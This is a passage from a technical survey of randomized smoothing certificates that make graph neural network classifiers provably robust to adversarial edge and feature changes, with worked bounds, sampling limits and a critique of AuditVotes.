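The worst classifier answers $y$ on graphs without the edge first, since they have the higher ratio. If the vote share of $y$ on $G$ is at most 0.999, these graphs can account for all of it, and they make up only 40% of the random graphs drawn from $G'$. Class $y$ may then lose, and there is no certificate. If the share $p$ is higher, some of the votes must come from graphs that have the edge, so the share on $G'$ is at least

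$$0.4+600\,(p-0.999).$$

This exceeds 0.5 when $p>0.999+0.1/600\approx 0.9992$. The required share is so high because 60% of the random copies of $G'$ contain the attacker's edge, but the noise adds it to only one in a thousand random copies of $G$. A vote on $G$ therefore gives almost no evidence about how the GNN classifies graphs with this edge.

With $p_+=0.01$ and $p_-=0.6$, a noisy graph lacks the attacker's edge with probability 0.99 when the noise is applied to $G$ and 0.6 when it is applied to $G'$. Votes on graphs without the edge can therefore form a majority on $G'$ by themselves. A class with a share $p$ of the votes on $G$ has a share of at least $p\cdot 0.6/0.99$ on $G'$, which exceeds 0.5 when $p>0.825$.

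However, the graph is much noisier. With $p_+=0.001$ and $p_-=0.4$, an average paper in Cora-ML keeps 3.4 of its 5.7 neighbours and gains 2.8 random ones. With $p_+=0.01$ and $p_-=0.6$, it keeps 2.3 and gains 28, so more than nine in ten of its neighbours are random. A vote share of 0.825 is useful only if the GNN can still classify papers in such a graph. The table gives the required vote shares for these and two other settings.

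| $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Real neighbours kept | Random neighbours added | Share for one addition | Share for two additions | Share for one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.6 | 28 | 0.9949 | 0.99995 | 0.9949 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.9992 | 0.9994 | 0.800 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 28 | 0.825 | 0.986 | 0.697 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.833 | impossible | 0.700 |

The first and third rows add the same number of random neighbours. Raising $p_-$ from 0.01 to 0.6 removes 3.4 more real neighbours but lowers the share required to certify a prediction against one added edge from 0.9949 to 0.825.

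The last row uses noise that only deletes edges. For one change, it requires almost the same vote shares as the row above without adding any random neighbours. Its formulas are short. A certificate for $r_d$ deletions requires

$$p>1-\tfrac12\,p_-^{\,r_d},$$

and one for $r_a$ additions requires $p\cdot p_-^{\,r_a}>\tfrac12$. With $p_-=0.6$, the noise deletes two added edges together in only 36% of votes. In the other 64%, the graph contains an edge that the noise never produces from $G$, so even a unanimous vote on $G$ proves nothing about them. For deletions, a share close enough to 1 is sufficient at any budget.

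### Larger budgets

For larger budgets the same procedure has more regions. Suppose the attacker adds one edge and deletes another, and the noise has $p_+=0.01$ and $p_-=0.6$. The regions $q=0$, $1$ and $2$ have probabilities 0.396, 0.598 and 0.006 under $G$, and 0.006, 0.598 and 0.396 under $G'$. In the worst case, the votes on $G$ fill $q=0$ first and the rest fall in $q=1$, where each vote counts equally on both graphs. The share on $G'$ is therefore at least $0.006+(p-0.396)$, which exceeds 0.5 when $p>0.89$.

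The bound is the same for every graph $G'$ with the same $r_a$ and $r_d$, whichever edges the attacker changes. The worst case within a budget always uses the whole budget, so one calculation covers all allowed graphs. It also covers all nodes with the same vote count. The disadvantage is that a change in a distant part of the graph uses as much of the budget as a change at the target node. Smoothing methods that use the graph's structure try to avoid this.

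A budget of 20 changes needs 21 regions on both Cora-ML and PubMed, although PubMed has 194 million node pairs. Bojchevski and colleagues extended the method to data with more than two values per entry and reproduced Lee and colleagues' certified accuracies on ImageNet in 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days. Both groups use high-precision arithmetic because the probabilities can be too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, and Lee and colleagues found that rounding would make the error uncontrollable.

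Only the time to compute the bound is independent of graph size. Collecting the votes still requires running the GNN on entire random graphs, which takes longer for larger graphs and accounts for most of the computing time. Certifying all the test nodes of Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes, or about half a second per node.

### More than two classes

A vote share above 0.5 guarantees a win, but with seven classes a smaller share can also win. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore bound the runner-up's vote share too. In the worst case, the winner gets as few votes on $G'$ as possible and the runner-up gets as many as possible. The greedy algorithm places the winner's votes in the regions with the highest likelihood ratio, as before, and the runner-up's votes in the regions with the lowest.

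Suppose the winner has a share of 0.78 on $G$, the runner-up 0.10, and the remaining 0.12 is spread over five other classes. The noise has $p_+=0.01$ and $p_-=0.6$, and the attacker adds one edge to produce $G'$. The winner keeps a share of at least $0.78\cdot 0.6/0.99=0.473$, which is too low for a certificate that requires more than 0.5. The runner-up may receive all votes on noisy graphs that contain the edge, which make up 0.01 of the votes on $G$ and 0.4 on $G'$. The other 0.09 of its share on $G$ becomes at most $0.09\cdot 0.6/0.99=0.055$, so its total on $G'$ is at most 0.455. This is below the winner's 0.473, so the prediction is certified against the addition of one edge.

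This version needs confidence limits for all classes at once, which are slightly less precise than a limit for one class. Bojchevski and colleagues found that it certified more nodes than the simpler version in most cases, although the simpler version was better at large radii. For feature changes on Cora-ML, the average difference in certified ratio was only 0.012. Wang and colleagues' tightness proof covers this version when $p_+=p_-$, and they note that Bojchevski and colleagues gave no formal proof for unequal probabilities.

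### Edges and features together, and whole graphs

Smoothing can also cover an attacker who rewrites abstracts. Bojchevski and colleagues use separate flip probabilities and budgets for edges and word features because the two have different densities. In Cora-ML, 1.8% of the feature entries are 1, while 0.2% of node pairs have an edge. A simpler method would combine edges and features into one binary vector and use a single pair of flip probabilities, which would ignore this difference.

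Because the noise on edges is independent of the noise on features, every region of the joint problem combines one edge region with one feature region. The probabilities multiply, and so do the likelihood ratios. With edge budgets $r_a, r_d$ and feature budgets $s_a, s_d$, the number of regions is

$$(r_a+r_d+1)(s_a+s_d+1).$$

Changing two edges and three words creates $3\times 4=12$ regions. If all four budgets were 99, there would be about 39,600 regions, which is still manageable. The greedy algorithm works as before, except that the regions must be sorted by their ratios, which no longer depend on a single count.

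In the Cora-ML test of this method, the noise deleted each edge with probability 0.4 and each word feature with probability 0.6. It added each missing edge or word feature with probability 0.00002, which adds only about 80 edges to the whole graph. The certificates were slightly weaker than those for an attacker who can change only edges or only features, and additions were especially hard to certify.

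For a model that classifies whole graphs, the noise acts on the adjacency matrix of the graph being classified, and the calculation is otherwise the same. Bojchevski and colleagues tested this on MUTAG with a graph isomorphism network, a GNN in which each node adds up its neighbours' values. With $p_+=0.2$ and $p_-=0.4$, they certified a large share of the graphs. MUTAG's molecules have about 18 atoms on average, so $p_+=0.2$ adds only about three random neighbours per atom, whereas in Cora-ML it would add about 560 per paper. Small graphs can therefore be smoothed with a higher $p_+$, which makes added edges much easier to certify. With the MUTAG probabilities, certifying one added edge requires a vote share of 0.833, compared with 0.9992 for $p_+=0.001$ and the same $p_-$.

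Schuchardt and colleagues point out that smoothing must preserve a model's equivariance if the certificate is to cover renumbered graphs too. Noise that depends only on whether a pair of nodes has an edge is unaffected by how the nodes are numbered, so smoothing an equivariant GNN with it gives an equivariant classifier.

### Estimating the vote from samples

Bojchevski and colleagues draw 1,000 random graphs to determine each node's winning class, then a million to estimate that class's share of the votes. Each random graph provides one vote for every node.

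If the winning class receives $m$ of $N$ votes, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower limit for its true share,

$$\underline{p}=B(\alpha;\ m,\ N-m+1),$$

where $B(\alpha;a,b)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. At a true share of $\underline p$, a result of $m$ votes or more would have a probability of only $\alpha$. Because the bound $\rho(p)$ rises with $p$, using a lower limit in place of the true share keeps the certificate valid. With several classes, Bojchevski and colleagues use $\alpha$ divided by the number of classes for each limit, so that all limits hold together with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Wang and colleagues do the same and also cap the runner-up's upper limit at one minus the winner's lower limit.

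Whether a node has a certificate can depend on the number of samples. Suppose the winning class receives 83% of the votes, the noise has $p_+=0.01$ and $p_-=0.6$, and $\alpha=0.01$. With a million samples, the lower confidence limit on that class's probability is 0.829, which is above the 0.825 required to certify the node against one added edge. With 10,000 samples, the default of Wang and colleagues, the limit is about 0.821, and the node has no certificate.

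For $p_+=0.001$ and $p_-=0.4$, the required share is 0.9992, so even a unanimous vote is not enough with fewer than about 5,500 samples. With a million samples, the certificate fails if more than roughly 770 votes go to other classes. A unanimous vote gives a lower limit of $\alpha^{1/N}$, which is always below 1, so the number of samples caps the radius even for a GNN that never changes its answer.

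### Training and using the smoothed classifier

The certificate holds however the base classifier was trained, but a GNN trained only on the original graph may classify poorly on noisy graphs, so the correct class gets few votes. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore apply the same noise during training. For feature changes on Cora-ML, training with noise consistently raised the certified ratio.

They also tried training the smoothed classifier directly, by averaging the GNN's outputs over up to 100 random graphs at each training step. This had helped with images, but on Cora-ML a single random graph per step worked best. They suggest this may be because noise in one image affects only that image, while one noisy graph can change the predictions for many nodes. They left adversarial training to future work, because the standard gradient-based method for finding attacks is poorly suited to binary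 data.

Because the certificate covers only the majority vote, the deployed model must take a vote for each prediction. That vote uses a limited number of random graphs, so its winner can differ from the winner of the exact vote, which is all the certificate guarantees. Suppose an attack within the certified budget reduces the winner's true share to 0.51 and all other votes go to one rival. The rival would then win a vote over 100 random graphs nearly 40% of the time, and a vote over 10,000 graphs about 2% of the time.

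## How large the smoothed radii are and what keeps them small

The smoothing certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues applies to any GNN, but its radii for edge changes are small. They are smaller than the radii for feature changes, and smaller for added edges than for deleted ones. The fragility of GNNs is only part of the reason. The noise, the number of samples and the proof also limit the radii, even for a perfectly stable network.

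### Measured radii for edge changes

In 2020, Bojchevski and colleagues smoothed a GCN, a GAT and an APPNP model and plotted the share of certified nodes at each radius. APPNP was the most robust of the three against edge changes, and GAT against feature changes. Certificates against added edges were the hardest to obtain, which the researchers think is because most papers in the graph have few edges. They concluded that none of the models was really robust, especially against edge changes.

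Lai, Wu and colleagues (2025) give exact figures for the same certificate in *AuditVotes*, where they used it as a baseline. They tested a GCN on nodes absent from the training graph, so it could not have memorised their neighbourhoods. Wang and colleagues had earlier published results for noise with a single flip probability. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Source | Dataset | Noise | Attacker's changes | 0 edges | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges | 20 edges |
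|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2021) | Cora | One flip probability | Either kind | – | 55 | 50 | 49 | – |
| Lai and colleagues (2025) | Cora-ML | $p_+=0$, $p_-=0.8$ | Deletions | 78.1 | 65.1 | 54.9 | – | 48.8 |
| Lai and colleagues (2025) | CiteSeer | $p_+=0$, $p_-=0.8$ | Deletions | 70.0 | 59.6 | 55.0 | – | 51.7 |
| Lai and colleagues (2025) | PubMed | $p_+=0$, $p_-=0.8$ | Deletions | 78.8 | 71.2 | 65.6 | – | 58.7 |
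| Lai and colleagues (2025) | Cora-ML | $p_+=0.2$, $p_-=0.6$ | Additions | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | – | 14.0 |

At five deletions, the smoothed GCN's certified accuracy is already below the accuracy of the feature-only MLP that Gosch, Chen and colleagues trained, by 9 points on Cora-ML, 11 on CiteSeer and 2 on PubMed. The two groups used different labelled nodes, so the PubMed gap means little, but the other two gaps are harder to explain by that difference.

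For classification of whole graphs, Wang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 0.45 on MUTAG for 5 or 10 edge changes and 0.40 for 15. By comparison, always predicting the more common of MUTAG's two classes would be correct for at least half of the molecules.

An attacker who can delete 20 edges can isolate any paper with up to 20 neighbours, which includes most papers in Cora-ML. If the noise only deletes edges, an isolated paper stays isolated in every random graph, so every vote depends only on its abstract. A certificate for 20 deletions therefore proves that the smoothed GCN assigns such a paper the class that the GCN would choose from its abstract alone.

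### Why feature radii are larger

The same method also gives radii for changes to the words in abstracts, but these are not comparable with edge radii. Bojchevski and colleagues averaged each node's largest certified radius over the nodes of Cora-ML for a GCN.

| $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Average radius, deleted words | Average radius, added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
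| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

An average paper in Cora-ML has about 51 of the 2,879 possible words and 5.7 neighbours. Noise with $p_+=0.01$ adds about 28 random words to the abstract, so the real words still make up a sizeable share. The same probability applied to edges adds about 28 random neighbours, five times the number of real ones.

With feature noise, accuracy varied by at most 2% between noise levels, and more noise even raised it above the original GCN's. Bojchevski and colleagues compare this to dropout, a common training technique that randomly omits inputs. With edge noise, however, accuracy fell as the flip probabilities rose.

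### Comparison with the older certificates

Bojchevski and colleagues compared smoothing with two certificates that do not use random noise. Each has a local and a global budget, so the researchers set both equal to the smoothing radius.

The comparison with the convex relaxation of Zügner and Günnemann covered only feature changes, for a GCN on Cora-ML. Smoothing certified slightly more nodes than the relaxation against deleted words and fewer against added words. However, the relaxation certifies nodes against any mixture of additions and deletions within its budget, so at the same radius its guarantee covers more attacks.

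Against edge deletions, smoothing certified many more nodes than the PageRank certificate of Bojchevski and Günnemann, and its lead grew with the radius. The comparison used only 50 random test nodes because the older method has to solve a slow relaxed problem when the budget is global, and it left out edge additions because that calculation took more than 12 hours. The older method counts directed edges, so a smoothing radius of 5 corresponds to 10 of its changes. The older method also had an advantage, because the attacker could not delete the edges of a spanning tree.

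Neither comparison shows which kind of proof is tighter, because the older certificates apply to the base classifier and the new one applies to its smoothed version, which tends to be more robust. Bojchevski and colleagues say that a fair comparison is impossible.

### The limit on added edges

Noise that only deletes edges gives good certificates against deletions but sets a strict limit for additions. A certificate against $r_a$ additions requires $p\cdot p_-^{\,r_a}>\tfrac12$, and the vote share $p$ cannot exceed 1, so the noise has to satisfy

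$$p_-^{\,r_a}>\tfrac12.$$

With $p_+=0$ and $p_-=0.8$, three added edges all disappear with probability 0.512 and four with probability 0.41, so no GNN can be certified against more than three additions, even if all its votes agree. In the feature results above, the average radius for added words under the same noise was 2.14 out of a possible 3, and raising $p_+$ to 0.01 increased it to 4.94.

A small $p_+$ removes the strict limit, but certification then requires an almost unanimous vote. With $p_+=0.0001$, the noise adds only about 0.3 random neighbours per paper in Cora-ML. If $p_-$ is also set to 0.8, a certificate against four added edges requires a vote share of 0.9997.

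### The limit from sampling

For deletions, the limit comes from the number of samples. With $\alpha=0.01$, a unanimous vote over a million random graphs proves only that the true share is above $1-4.6\times10^{-6}$. Since a certificate against $r_d$ deletions needs a share above $1-\tfrac12 p_-^{\,r_d}$, the radius cannot grow beyond the point where

$$\tfrac12\,p_-^{\,r_d}>4.6\times10^{-6}.$$

With $p_-=0.4$, the left side is $8.4\times10^{-6}$ for 12 deletions and $3.4\times10^{-6}$ for 13, so the limit is 12. Drawing ten times as many samples raises the limit only to 15. The table gives both limits for noise that only deletes edges.

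| $p_-$ | Neighbours kept by an average Cora-ML paper | Most additions | Most deletions, 10,000 samples | Most deletions, a million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 1 | 13 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 3 | 31 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 | 66 | 110 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 13 | 136 | 226 |

These radii assume a GNN that gives the same answer on every random graph, so they are upper limits. At $p_-=0.8$, a million samples would allow a radius of 51 deletions, but Lai and colleagues found a certified accuracy of only 48.8% for 20 deletions on Cora-ML. At that noise level, the GCN's inconsistent votes limit the radius more than the number of samples does.

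### More noise, less information

Stronger noise raises both limits, but it also removes the information that makes a GNN more accurate than an MLP. Deleting edges does comparatively little harm. In tests by Lai and colleagues, the smoothed GCN still classified 78.1% of the Cora-ML test nodes correctly, although the noise left the average node with about one of its neighbours.

Adding edges does much more damage. Lai and colleagues report that accuracy drops below 50% at $p_+=0.1$, which gives each paper in Cora-ML about 280 random neighbours. At $p_+=0.2$, it is 14.0% for every budget. A smoothed GCN that gave every paper the same class would produce this pattern, because its predictions would be correct for only one of the seven classes and would never change.

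On PubMed, the same noise gives each paper nearly 4,000 random neighbours, and the GCN ran out of memory.

### A proof that ignores how the model works

Assuming a worst-case base classifier also keeps the radii small. Four new edges between papers far from the target cannot change a two-layer GCN's prediction, because they are outside the target's receptive field. Yet under deletion-only noise with $p_-=0.8$, the certificate cannot cover them, because some possible classifier might give a different answer whenever at least one of the four is present.

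Bojchevski and colleagues list as a limitation that their method doesn't use properties of the model such as smoothness, meaning that similar inputs give similar outputs. It also ignores that neighbouring nodes usually receive the same class. Using such properties could enlarge the radius without more noise, but the certificate would then no longer apply to every GNN.

### Edges that are already in the graph

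If a received graph may already contain forged edges, the deletion radius is the relevant one. Bojchevski and colleagues argue that attackers can usually add edges more easily than remove them, which makes deletion certificates the practical goal. Noise that only deletes edges suits these certificates because each random graph drops most of the forged edges.

A certificate computed on the received graph, after the attack, requires a much lower vote share than one computed on the clean graph. Suppose an attacker forges three citations and the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8. The clean-graph certificate needs a vote share above 0.977 to show that adding any three edges would leave the prediction unchanged. The received-graph certificate needs a share above 0.744 to show the same for removing any three edges. With four forged citations, no vote share is high enough for the clean-graph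 certificate, and the received-graph certificate needs a share above 0.795.

The two guarantees have different uses, however. The guarantee issued in advance ensures that no attack within the budget will succeed. The later guarantee applies only if the received graph still produces a clear enough vote, and an attacker can forge edges to prevent that. An attacker within the budget cannot get a changed prediction certified, apart from sampling error, but can leave the analyst without a certificate.

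### Cleaning the random graphs

Lai and colleagues keep the strong noise and repair each random graph before the GCN classifies its nodes. The repair uses only the papers' abstracts to estimate how similar each pair is. It then removes edges between dissimilar papers and adds edges between similar ones, in roughly the numbers that the noise is expected to have added and deleted. The repair is a fixed function applied before the GCN, so the two together are another base classifier, and the original certificate covers them without a new proof.

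They tested three similarity measures. JacAug divides the number of words that two abstracts share by the number that occur in either. FAEAug is a small neural network that predicts edges from features. SimAug averages several cosine similarities with trained weights for the words. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for 20 changes, with the same noise as before.

| Dataset | Attacker's changes | No repair | JacAug | FAEAug | SimAug |
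|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 20 additions | 14.0 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 71.2 |
| CiteSeer | 20 additions | 14.7 | 48.6 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| PubMed | 20 additions | Out of memory | 73.2 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Cora-ML | 20 deletions | 48.8 | 63.7 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| CiteSeer | 20 deletions | 51.7 | 58.2 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| PubMed | 20 deletions | 58.7 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 66.2 |

Lai and colleagues report a 409% improvement for additions on Cora-ML with their full method, but the baseline is a GCN made useless by the noise. A practitioner using plain smoothing would choose a much lower $p_+$ and get smaller radii with reasonable accuracy.

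The repaired model may also make little use of the citations. Whatever the citation graph contains, the repair links every pair of papers whose similarity is above the upper threshold and no pair below the lower threshold, so only pairs between the two can carry information about real or forged edges. On CiteSeer and PubMed, SimAug's certified accuracy was the same at 20 additions as at none. A certificate against 20 additions needs a vote share of about 0.978 at this noise level, so for every test node it classified correctly, the repaired GCN gave the same answer on almost every random graph. In the repaired Cora-ML graph, 92% of edges join papers of the same class, compared with 85% in the original.

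A natural baseline for this method is therefore a GCN run on a graph built only from abstracts, which edge changes cannot affect. Compared with the MLP results of Gosch, Chen and colleagues, SimAug's certified accuracy for 20 added edges is 3 points lower on Cora-ML, about equal on CiteSeer and 7 points higher on PubMed. Differences in the labelled nodes could explain the first two results. The PubMed result suggests that a repaired graph can be better than no graph, but the extra accuracy may come from links between similar abstracts rather than from citations.

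Repairing the graphs with SimAug reduced the total time for training and certification on Cora-ML from 9 minutes 46 seconds to 9 minutes 4 seconds, because the repaired graphs have fewer edges.

### Counting only confident votes

The other component of AuditVotes discards votes in which the GCN's confidence is below a threshold. In preliminary tests in a shorter paper by Lai and Zhou, also titled *AuditVotes*, 87% of the votes with confidence above 0.5 were correct on Cora-ML, against 42% of the others. With the filter, and without repairing the graph, the accuracy that Lai and colleagues report as certified for 20 deletions rose from 48.8% to 57.3% on Cora-ML and from 51.7% to 61.3% on CiteSeer. For additions, the filter usually made little difference, and with JacAug on CiteSeer it lowered the figure from 48.6% to 38.9%.

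The proof behind these figures has a gap. Lai and colleagues state that their theorem holds for any filter. The theorem compares vote shares among the votes that remain after filtering, but it uses each region's probability among all random graphs. Discarding votes changes these probabilities, and can change them differently for the original and the attacked graph. Lai and Zhou write out the step where the condition on the filter disappears.

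The theorem fails in a small example where the attacker adds one edge, with $p_+=0.01$ and $p_-=0.6$. The GNN predicts $y$ on random graphs without this edge and another class on random graphs with it. The filter keeps every vote on graphs with the edge but only a tenth of the votes on graphs without it.

- On the original graph, the votes for $y$ have a total probability of $0.99\cdot0.1=0.099$ and the votes for the other class 0.01. Class $y$ has 91% of the remaining votes, more than the 82.5% that the formula requires, so the prediction receives a certificate.
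- On the attacked graph, the votes for $y$ have a total probability of $0.6\cdot0.1=0.06$ and the others 0.4. Class $y$ now has 13% of the remaining votes and loses.

A real confidence filter need not behave like this, and the filtered predictions may well be stable. But the figures with the filter are unproven, unlike those for the repair step alone. Counting each discarded vote as a vote for an extra class, "no answer", which can never win, would close this gap. The multi-class certificate would then apply, but with shares calculated from all votes, including the discarded ones. A filter that discards many votes would therefore lower the winner's share, and much of the reported gain might disappear.

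### Changing how the network trains

A network whose votes agree more often has a larger radius at the same noise level, and training for this agreement has worked on images. Lai and colleagues cite a method that raised certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset from 26.2% to 48.9% at a radius of 0.7, but increased training time from 53 minutes to 11.4 hours. They say few researchers have tried such methods on graphs.

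*Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) builds on contrastive learning, which trains a GNN without labels to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same node and dissimilar ones to different nodes. Its method, randomized edgedrop smoothing, deletes each edge with a fixed probability during training and voting. The guarantee also holds for a classifier trained afterwards on the representations. Because the noise adds no edges, the random graphs of a large network stay sparse.

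Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 43.96% against ten added edges on OGB-arxiv, a citation graph much larger than PubMed. This is a high radius for additions. Under the limit for deletion-only noise, it requires all ten added edges to disappear in more than half of the random graphs, so the noise must delete each edge with a probability above 0.933, which leaves a node with fewer than 7% of its neighbours on average. The method also converts the similarity of two representations into a probability with a formula based on the Weibull distribution, so the guarantee depends on how well this formula describes the trained network.

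Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, changes the weights instead. His model, GCORN, is a GCN trained to keep its weight matrices close to orthonormal, so that a layer does not amplify differences between its inputs. The method is designed for attacks on node features, and its theory concerns expected robustness, which is an average rather than a worst case. It could improve edge certificates only indirectly, by making the votes on noisy graphs more consistent. The limits from deletion-only noise and from sampling would still be the same as for an ordinary GCN.

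## Smoothing certificates that use the graph's structure

The smoothing certificates described so far cover base classifiers whose output may depend on any edge or word in the graph, whereas a message-passing GNN's prediction depends only on what reaches the target through its receptive field. A proof that uses this fact can certify predictions against attacks far too strong for ordinary smoothing. Other methods still treat the GNN as a black box but adapt the noise to where the attacker can reach.

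### Intercepting messages

Ordinary smoothing gives little protection against an attacker who takes over whole nodes, since the average certified radii that Bojchevski and colleagues measured on Cora-ML cover fewer than half the words of one abstract. In *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who controls up to $\rho$ nodes after training and can replace all their features but cannot change any edge.

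Their noise deletes each edge with probability $p_d$ and masks each node with probability $p_a$, which means replacing all its features with a fixed vector learned in training. If no message from the attacker's nodes reaches the target in a random graph, the GNN gives the same answer for that graph before and after the attack. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that at least one such message arrives. The attack can then take at most a share $\Delta$ of the votes from the winning class $y$ and give at most the same share to the runner-up $c$, so the prediction is safe if

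$$p_y-\Delta > p_c+\Delta.$$

Suppose the attacker controls one node two hops from the target, a single path joins them, and the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.5 and masks nothing. Both edges survive with probability $0.5^2=0.25$, so certifying the prediction requires the top class to lead the runner-up by more than 0.5 in vote share. For a direct neighbour the survival probability is 0.5, so the lead would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Masking helps in both cases, because the attacker can't affect the prediction through a message whose sender's features are masked.

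With several paths $q$ of length $|q|$ from node $w$ to the target, the probability that a message arrives is at most

$$\Delta_w=(1-p_a)\Big[1-\prod_{q}\big(1-(1-p_d)^{|q|}\big)\Big].$$

Two separate two-hop paths in the example raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.44. For an attacker with $\rho$ nodes, the method takes the $\rho$ largest values of $\Delta_w$ in the receptive field and combines them as if all paths were independent:

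$$\Delta\le 1-\prod_{i=1}^{\rho}(1-\Delta_i).$$

The formula overestimates the probability when paths share an edge. If two attacked nodes both reach the target through the same neighbour, the true probability in the example is 0.375, but the formula gives 0.44. The attacker does better by choosing nodes on separate branches, so the overestimate usually weakens the certificate only slightly. For the quarter of Cora-ML papers whose receptive field is a tree, Scholten and colleagues also computed $\Delta$ exactly and found that this improved the results little.

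The radius has an upper limit for any GNN, because a certificate requires $\Delta<0.5$ even if every vote agrees. With masking alone, $\Delta=1-p_a^{\rho}$, so a radius of ten nodes requires masking more than 93% of all nodes. Deleting edges as well raises the limit, especially for distant attackers. In one test on Cora-ML, the noise masked 79.4% of the nodes and deleted 31% of the edges. A message then gets through with probability 0.14 from a direct neighbour and 0.10 from a node two hops away on a single path. This limits the radius to four attacked neighbours or six attacked nodes at two hops, whereas masking alone at the same rate limits it to three nodes at any distance.

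### Accuracy and run time

The smoothed GAT in this test classified 79% of held-out Cora-ML papers correctly. To reach that accuracy, the researchers added a skip connection that feeds the target's own unmasked abstract through the network without edges, so the guarantee no longer covers an attacker who controls the target itself. An MLP is immune to any number of rewritten neighbours, and Gosch, Chen and colleagues trained one on Cora-ML that had an accuracy of 74.0%. The smoothed GAT's certified accuracy can therefore exceed the MLP's by at most about five points, though the two groups used different labelled nodes.

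Most of the reported comparisons are for attackers two hops away. Against these attackers, combining edge deletion with masking worked better than either alone on Cora-ML and CiteSeer, while edge deletion alone worked best on PubMed. GNNs with attention gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than the GCN, perhaps because random deletions disturb the GCN's degree-based weights. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, the smoothed GCN was only 53% accurate.

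Removing edges before classification strengthens this certificate because fewer paths lead to the target node. On Cora-ML, a preprocessing step that reduced the graph from 15,962 to 14,606 directed edges significantly increased the share of certified nodes, while accuracy stayed at 80%. The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot influence the preprocessing.

The certificate is also quick to compute. On Cora-ML it took 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds to list the paths, whereas sparse smoothing took up to 25 minutes. It is faster because it uses 2,000 random graphs instead of a million, and so few are enough because the masking rate sets a largest possible radius. The run-time test masked 85% of nodes, which limits the radius to four nodes. At that radius $\Delta=1-0.85^4=0.478$, so the winning class needs about 97.8% of the votes if one rival gets the rest. A unanimous vote over 2,000 graphs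 shows that its share is at least about 99.7%. More samples could not certify a fifth node, because $0.85^5$ is below one half.

### Why inserted edges break the bound

The formula for $\Delta$ uses the paths in the analyst's graph. If the attacker in the example also links the node two hops away directly to the target, the probability that a message arrives rises from 0.25 to $1-0.5\cdot0.75=0.625$, and the certificate no longer holds. An attacker who can insert edges freely can link every node they control directly to the target. Message interception therefore certifies robustness to arbitrary feature changes at a limited number of nodes, but gives no guarantee against an attacker who adds edges later.

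The certificate can cover nodes that an attacker inserted before the graph was received, since their edges are visible. If the noise cuts such a node off from the target, the prediction is the same as if the node had never existed. Only edge deletion helps here, because a masked node still sends a message. For a GCN, the count should also include paths one hop longer than the number of layers, because an inserted node changes the degree of each node it connects to, and message weights depend on degrees.

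### Noise at selected nodes only

Masking discards a whole abstract even if the attacker can change only some of its words. Ordinary smoothing keeps part of every abstract but adds noise to all of them, even if the attacker controls only one. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) combines the two ideas by selecting each node with probability $p$ and flipping words only at the selected nodes. The attacker may change at most $r$ nodes, adding at most $r_a$ words and deleting at most $r_d$ in total, and the edges stay fixed.

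The proof tracks which nodes the noise selects. If the noise misses an attacked node, the random graph contains that node's exact features, so the original and attacked graphs can never produce the same random graph. The noise misses at least one of the $r$ attacked nodes with probability $\Delta=1-p^r$, and the proof counts all those votes as lost. For the remaining votes, the proof applies an ordinary certificate for the $r$ attacked nodes, starting from the vote share $(p_y-\Delta)/(1-\Delta)$, and multiplies the result by $1-\Delta$. Any smoothing certificate with independent noise works here, so a new threat model does not need a new proof.

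For noise that only deletes words, each with probability $p_-$, the condition reduces to

$$p_y>1-\left(p^{\,r}-\tfrac12\right)p_-^{\,r_d}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary condition for deletions. Suppose the attacker deletes 40 words from one abstract and $p_-=0.95$. Ordinary smoothing needs a vote share above 0.936, and the hierarchical version with $p=0.8$ needs 0.961. In return, a fifth of the abstracts stay complete in each random graph, whereas ordinary smoothing cuts the average abstract from 51 words to fewer than three. The hierarchical version helps only if the complete abstracts raise the vote share by more than 2.5 points. It also requires $p^r$ to exceed one half, so at $p=0.8$ it cannot certify any GNN against more than three attacked nodes.

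Scholten and colleagues compared the three kinds of noise for a GAT on Cora-ML, with an attacker who deletes up to 40 words at one node. Ordinary smoothing was more accurate than masking but certified fewer correct predictions. Hierarchical smoothing gave better combinations of accuracy and certified predictions than either, mainly when the attacker controlled few nodes but could change many words. The results are mostly plots of the best settings from a large search, and accuracy varied by 3 to 4 points between data splits, so small gaps between the curves mean little.

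The gain depends on limiting how many nodes the attacker can change. If the attacker can change a few words at every node, the method is no better than ordinary smoothing. Unlike message interception, it ignores distance, so an attacked node at the other end of the graph counts as much as a direct neighbour. According to the paper, the method could in principle incorporate certificates for edge changes, but the paper implements it only for features.

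### Different noise in different parts of a graph

Whether a molecule is harmful may depend almost entirely on one ring of atoms. An ordinary certificate for graph classification has a single budget for all edges, so the most sensitive part of the graph limits the radius everywhere. *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification* (Osselin, Kenlay and Dong, 2023) divides the node pairs into regions and flips each pair in region $i$ with probability $p_i$. The attacker has a separate budget for each region and may add or delete up to $R_i$ edges in region $i$.

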